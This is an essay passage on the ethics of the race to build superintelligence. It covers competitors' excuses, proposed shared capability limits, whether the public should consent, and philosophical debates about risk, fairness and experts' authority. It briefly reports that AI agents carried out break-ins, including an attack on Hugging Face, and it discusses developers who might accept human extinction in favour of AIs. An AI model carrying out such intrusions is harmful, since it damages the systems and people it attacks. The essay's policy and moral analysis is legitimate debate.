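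The developer might also share responsibility for what its competitors do. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, argues that the airmen who firebombed Dresden are each accountable for the destruction because they intentionally took part in it, even though no single crew made much difference. His argument applies better to employees of one company than to rival companies, which are trying to beat each other rather than carry out a joint plan. But a company that publishes a technique knowing that less careful rivals will use it gives them some help, even if it disapproves of them.

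### What every rival can say

Anthropic isn't the only company that can argue that a rival would build advanced AI anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers working on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Altman worried other developers would not put safety limits on similar tools, while OpenAI continued its own work. A Chinese developer could make much the same argument about American developers.

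If five companies each join the race to keep a less careful one from winning, most of them have misjudged either themselves or their rivals, because they can't all be the most careful. People who stand to make a fortune are especially likely to make this mistake. In response to the January essay, Häggström suspected Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money.

Even if every company judges its rivals correctly, the argument that a rival would build it anyway can keep them all in a race that none of them wants. When the front row of a stadium stands up, everyone behind has to stand to see. Sitting down alone would achieve nothing, but they would all be more comfortable if they sat down together. A company that is racing only because of the others has a duty to look for an agreement and to accept one if it is offered on fair terms. If it lobbies against rules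 that would bind all its rivals, we can doubt that they were ever its real reason for racing.

The threat from authoritarian governments could give democracies a reason to stay ahead, but it doesn't explain why American companies need to race each other. Amodei made a similar point in January, when he proposed denying authoritarian governments advanced chips and using the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He wanted common laws to control the race between companies in democracies.

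### The limits proposed in late 2026

Developers have recently become much more willing to talk about slowing down together. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Later that month Amodei, alarmed by how quickly AI was advancing and by the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

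On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

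Pachocki had already suggested measuring progress towards such limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with the equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and offered to collaborate. He called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like write code, so companies could obey the limit and put more effort into that stage instead.

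Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this loophole. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best did overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a fixed limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

These proposals weaken the excuse that no one can stop alone. The excuse depends on what rivals would do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now both publicly said that they want common limits. Karpf writes that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. A company can still refuse to slow down alone, but not on the grounds that its main rivals would never consider slowing down with it.

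However, nothing yet binds them. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military projects, and that parties to an international agreement might cheat. He is more favourable to a leading company that uses up its lead to take extra precautions, but says any lead is now only a few months.

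China is a harder case. One reader, commenting on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, asks whether Amodei hasn't yet found the evidence that would make China stop. Since then, the break-ins by AI agents have provided some evidence of danger, and Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Those steps suggest that China's government is capable of taking the danger seriously, though a hotline isn't an agreement to slow down.

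### Does the public get a part in the decision?

OpenAI's leaders have said for years that the public should help decide. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 they wanted people to set the limits and goals of powerful AI democratically, although they thought stopping its development would be almost impossible. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* quotes them as admitting, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". They address their new proposal mainly to other AI companies. A company could keep its promise never to surrender human control while being the only judge of whether people were still in control.

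Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. In November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without restraint, and rules on the pace of development. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki also wants mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

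Laws would give American voters some influence through their representatives, which is more than a private agreement would. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and doubts that Amodei should have so much power over the pace of AI development when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same concern applies to the companies as a group. If they agreed to accept a 5% risk of extinction, the race would be safer, but the farmer would have no more say than before.

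Limits could still make it easier to ask for the public's approval. In an unrestricted race, companies keep releasing stronger models, and there is no obvious time to hold a vote. If companies had to stop at each limit until they showed that their safeguards worked, governments could also require public approval before letting them continue.

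## Is the public's concern with consent and fairness a moral position or a mistake?

Requiring public approval at each limit makes sense only if people are right to want a say. Officials have sometimes assumed that people object to a technology only because they misunderstand it. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) reports that the US Department of Energy gave a psychiatrist $85,000 to help counter the public's "irrational fear" of nuclear power. According to one description, the project was an attempt to show that opponents of nuclear power were mentally ill.

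Better information about the odds is the remedy when people object to a risk only because they overestimate it, but it may not change the objections of people who object because nobody asked them or because someone else will get the profits.

### What a death count leaves out

Risk analysts usually measure a danger by how many deaths they expect from it. *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2010) shows that even this measure involves moral choices. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer in deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in deaths per employee, because each miner produced far more coal. A minister who needs a fixed amount of fuel could reasonably say that mining had become safer, and a union leader could reasonably deny it.

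Counting deaths gives the same weight to the old and the young, while counting years of life lost gives more weight to the young. Counting deaths also treats someone who chose a dangerous activity and benefited from it the same as someone who did neither. Slovic points out that treating these deaths as equal is itself a value judgment. It may be the right one, since a government has good reason to value its citizens' lives equally, but defending it requires a moral argument, which an engineer's training doesn't provide.

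Shrader-Frechette criticises experts for contrasting the "actual risk" they calculate with the "perceived risk" that worries the public. Experts' calculations also depend on disputed assumptions. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people exposed to pressed wood treated with formaldehyde could face a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000 over ten years. Experts at Harvard called the assessment premature, while others, including scientists at the American Cancer Society, thought it understated the danger.

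She concludes that there are no risks except perceived risks, which goes too far. Asbestos was killing workers before anybody knew it was dangerous. She is more convincing when she says that experts and the public often mean different things by "risk". If people call the reactor near their homes a high risk partly because they never agreed to it, a better estimate of the death toll doesn't show that they were wrong.

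Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also defends the emotions behind such complaints. She argues that sympathy and indignation can help us notice that a risk is unfair, which we might miss if we relied only on calculation. But indignation can be misplaced, so we still need a way to tell when it is justified.

### What does "voluntary" mean?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much less impressed by the public's judgments. In *Bad Deaths* (1997), he accepts that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that are involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly distributed or especially dreaded, but he thinks some of these judgments come from "selective attention and confusion". He argues that people face few risks wholly involuntarily, and that the real issue is how much it would cost to control a risk.

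A man who breathes smog in Los Angeles could move to the countryside, but we call his risk involuntary because he might lose his job and his friends by moving, whereas a skier can avoid the slopes by staying at home. What people know also matters, since a smoker who has never heard of lung cancer hasn't chosen to risk it. On this view, "involuntary" is mostly a vague way of saying that a risk is hard to avoid or poorly understood.

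If this concern is a mistake, a rule that gives special protection against involuntary risks could lead to more deaths by using money that would save more people elsewhere. Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules once assumed spending $30,000 for each life saved in a car and $5 million for each steelworker saved. The money spent on saving one steelworker could have saved about 167 people on the roads. Voluntariness hardly explains this gap, since most steelworkers choose their jobs, but the gap shows how much is at stake when regulators treat some deaths as worse than others. A defender of the steel rules could reply that a company owes protection to the workers it endangers, and can't meet that duty by making strangers' cars safer.

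Sunstein is right that voluntariness comes in degrees, and our definition already considers what people know and whether they can reasonably avoid a risk. But some cases are still clear. The farmer in Chad has no way to avoid a superintelligence, and nobody understands the danger well, so by Sunstein's own analysis this risk is about as involuntary as a risk can be.

His analysis also doesn't cover consent. The walker beside the golf course knew about the stray balls and could easily have avoided them, but she could still fairly complain that the club never asked her permission.

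Sunstein is more sympathetic to complaints about fairness. He thinks deaths deserve special attention if they are unfairly distributed, place large burdens on other people or involve unusual suffering. So he and Shrader-Frechette disagree more about whether it matters that people didn't choose a risk than about whether it matters who bears it.

### Four tests

We can examine the public's concern by asking whether a considered moral theory supports it, whether people apply it consistently, whether they would still hold it if they were fully informed, and whether we can separate it from errors about probability.

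The public's concern with consent and fairness has good support in moral theory. Hansson requires a fair exchange of risks in which the people exposed have some influence. Steigleder forbids imposing large risks unless people agree to them, there is an emergency, or doing so prevents a greater danger. Contractualists want a risk to be justifiable to each person who bears it, although they might approve a safe vaccine without asking anyone. None of these theories gives every individual a veto, so they support a weaker demand than some members of the public make.

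A utilitarian could object that philosophers built these theories to fit common intuitions, so it is no surprise that they agree with the public. In partial reply, Hansson sees no reason why our judgments about outcomes that are certain should always overrule our judgments about uncertain ones, because in many areas of life we have more experience of uncertainty. He would adjust both kinds of judgment until they fit together better. Utilitarians also rely on intuitions, such as the belief that suffering is bad, so they can't reject the public's judgments just because they are intuitive.

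People do less well on consistency, though some of the charges against them are unfair. The risk analysts Norman Rasmussen and Christopher Whipple accused the public of inconsistency for travelling by car while opposing nuclear power, which the two analysts considered safer. This would be inconsistent only if the chance of death were all that mattered. People can also care whether a risk is chosen or imposed, so someone who eats week-old prawns but won't serve them to guests isn't being inconsistent.

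Car exhaust is a harder case. Drivers harm other people's lungs without asking, and most of them hardly think about it. The defence that everyone does the same doesn't cover a child with asthma who lives beside a main road, because she doesn't drive. Few drivers would give up their cars because of her, so many people seem to apply the principle less strictly to risks they create themselves.

The same may be true of AI. An office worker might think that OpenAI should have asked her before training a more dangerous model, but still run an AI agent on a shared drive without asking the colleagues whose files it could delete. The difference in scale explains much of this, because her colleagues can probably restore the files. But if she doesn't think they deserve even a warning, she may care less about consent than about being in control herself.

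Politics can also affect where people apply the principle. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that cultural worldviews pervade both popular and expert judgments of risk. One person might demand consent for a government vaccination programme but not for factory smoke, while another does the opposite. Such inconsistency doesn't make the principle false, but it does make a poll on one technology a poor guide to whether people accept the principle in general.

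Full information would remove some complaints. During the First World War, the US Navy took the doorknobs off several battleships because doorknobs were thought to spread syphilis. A sailor who knew that they don't would have had no reason to complain that the Navy had exposed him to doorknobs without his consent.

But information can also create complaints. Hansson imagines two chemicals that each give cancer to about five in 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a cancer so rare that doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, an increase researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. People exposed to the second chemical might never suspect anything, and learning the truth would give them more to object to.

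It is harder to say how much fully informed people would care about consent and fairness when protecting them is expensive. Slovic writes that most of the EPA's budget went to hazardous waste because the public considered it urgent, although experts thought indoor air pollution was a greater health risk. If people learned how many more lives the money could save indoors, some would probably want to move it. Others might reply that a company dumped the waste on its neighbours, while much of the pollution in a family's home comes from its own stove. Both groups could know all the facts and still disagree about what the government owes to whom.

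Some people's objections to a risk depend on errors about probability, but the evidence suggests that such errors don't fully explain public concern. Slovic reports that laypeople, when asked, give estimates of a hazard's annual deaths that are somewhat similar to experts' figures, but their ratings of how risky the hazard is often don't match their own estimates. In one survey, laypeople ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities, while experts ranked it 20th. However, the ratings were related to characteristics such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations, so they don't show that people were thinking about consent.

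The limit on nuclear companies' liability helps separate a complaint about fairness from a mistake about the odds. By 1990, American law capped their payments after an accident at $7.2 billion, less than 3% of a Soviet estimate of what Chernobyl would cost. A woman living near a reactor could accept the industry's figure for the chance of an accident and still think it unfair that she and her neighbours would bear nearly all the losses. Shrader-Frechette also reports a weaker argument, that accidents must be likely because the industry would otherwise not need the limit. This doesn't follow, because a company may want protection from a very unlikely accident that would bankrupt it, but the mistake doesn't undermine the complaint about fairness.

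A sceptic might still suspect that what people say about consent only expresses dread, or changes with the wording of the question, as their estimates of the danger from AI seem to. Shrader-Frechette answers the point about dread well by arguing that explaining where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is unjustified. She accuses Freud of making this mistake when he tried to discredit religion by describing its psychological origins. Wording is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on polls, because a majority that disappears when a pollster rephrases the question was probably never very settled, but the philosophical arguments for consent don't depend on polls.

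### Knowing the odds and knowing what is permissible

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is a different skill from judging what may be done to people without their consent. A structural engineer can estimate how likely a town's old bridge is to collapse, but she has no special authority on whether the town may test it by forcing prisoners to walk across.

AI developers can estimate the danger better than outsiders because they can study models that outsiders have never seen. But their advantage is smaller than a bridge engineer's, who can learn from many past collapses, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. Shrader-Frechette cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that experts with only statistical data are as prone as laypeople to some errors about probability, such as assuming that a sample is typical of the whole group. The experts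 kept making this error even after the researchers had explained it.

She adds that experts tend to grow more confident as they gather more information, whether or not their predictions become more accurate. A developer who has read 10,000 test transcripts may therefore be too sure of his estimate, but he is still better placed to make one than a farmer who has read none.

Reading the transcripts helps him much less with the moral question. He may know better than most people what a superintelligence could do for the sick, which is relevant. But he has no special training in weighing that benefit against other people's right to refuse the risk, and he may have a fortune to gain from one answer.

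Moral philosophers have more relevant training. They know the standard arguments and are practised at finding cases that a principle can't handle, such as the gunman who gets below a risk threshold by choosing among thousands of revolvers. But they disagree about superintelligence as much as anyone. Bostrom and Torres, both philosophers, have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman also found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas, which should be irrelevant, affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. So philosophers can give useful advice on the moral question, but we shouldn't defer to them as we might defer to an engineer's report on a bridge.

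Even a philosopher with perfect judgment couldn't consent on anyone else's behalf. She might correctly conclude that developers need the farmer's agreement, but only he could give it.

### Do AI developers hold values that the public rejects?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about developers' moral judgment. It claims that a large fraction of AI developers are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and that the vast majority of the public rejects their view. The utilitarianism in question aims for the greatest total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AIs could be conscious and far happier than people, such a utilitarian might want to fill the universe with them, even if that meant human extinction.

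The evidence for the claim is weak. The only figures are estimates by one person, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, not survey results. He estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than we are, and about 5% because they expect AIs to be better at surviving. If he is right, at least 85% of AI professionals hold neither view. The 10% aren't necessarily utilitarians, since someone could think AI morally superior because it was more honest or just.

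AI Frontiers also points to personal connections. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found two of the main effective altruism organisations, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many utilitarians have joined it, but members need not be utilitarians, and a marriage is poor evidence of either spouse's moral views. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction.

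The paper cites no survey of the public's moral views. Most people would surely reject a plan to replace humanity with happy machines, but many of them would accept utilitarian reasoning in other cases. For example, they would want a new hospital built wherever it would save the most lives.

Utilitarians can also have very strong reasons to oppose the risk. For those who count every future life, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes superintelligence slightly safer. Bostrom's recent case for launching sooner leaves out the future people these utilitarians insist on counting.

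AI Frontiers replies that these utilitarians care about conscious beings in general and might accept human extinction if blissful AIs survived us. But they would need to be confident that the AIs were conscious, because if the AIs felt nothing, the utilitarians would have lost everything they value. AI Frontiers itself accepts that nobody has conclusive proof that AIs are conscious.

Utilitarians may support a rule requiring consent, because people often know their own interests best and developers who must ask permission have a reason to be careful. But they would break the rule if they were sure enough that doing so would do more good. It is therefore reasonable to worry about utilitarian developers, even though AI Frontiers hasn't shown how many there are.

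As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, the theory that each of us should care about other people's wellbeing in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This may be closer to what most people believe, but it would give people at OpenAI little reason to care about the farmer in Chad, who has almost no connection to them. A utilitarian would at least count his life as equal to Sam Altman's.

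AI Frontiers also suggests that the US government might eventually block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. But its best objection is that a small group shouldn't gamble with the future of civilisation, and blocking utilitarians wouldn't address that. If people who shared the average American's values replaced them, an equally small group would be in charge, and it still wouldn't have asked anyone's permission.

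### How decision-makers should respond

Kahan and Slovic argue that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids officials from dismissing the public's views of risk as mere failures of reasoning. Sunstein disagrees. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues acknowledge what may be the best argument for his position, which is that leaving decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis could keep people from using the law to fight over whose way of life is better. They still want procedures that are rational, responsive to the public and respectful of different worldviews, but admit that these will be difficult to devise.

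Even if consent and fairness matter morally, a poll showing that most people oppose a technology isn't enough reason to forbid it. Majorities have supported slavery and religious persecution, and they sometimes fear harmless things. But such a poll does give officials a reason to find out what people object to and to answer them.

Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients object to its using AI to read their scans. Some might object because they think the AI misses more tumours than doctors do, when in fact it misses fewer. Managers can correct that mistake by showing them the figures. Others may object because nobody asked their permission, and showing them the figures wouldn't resolve that. But the hospital could let those patients choose a human doctor and keep using the AI for everyone else.

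The developers of a superintelligence can't offer anyone that choice. They could still try to answer the objection by putting the decision to a vote, or by showing that waiting would be worse for the people exposed. They could also offer those people a binding share of the profits, though this would answer only a complaint about fairness. Correcting people's estimates of the danger would satisfy only those who would accept the risk if they knew the true odds.
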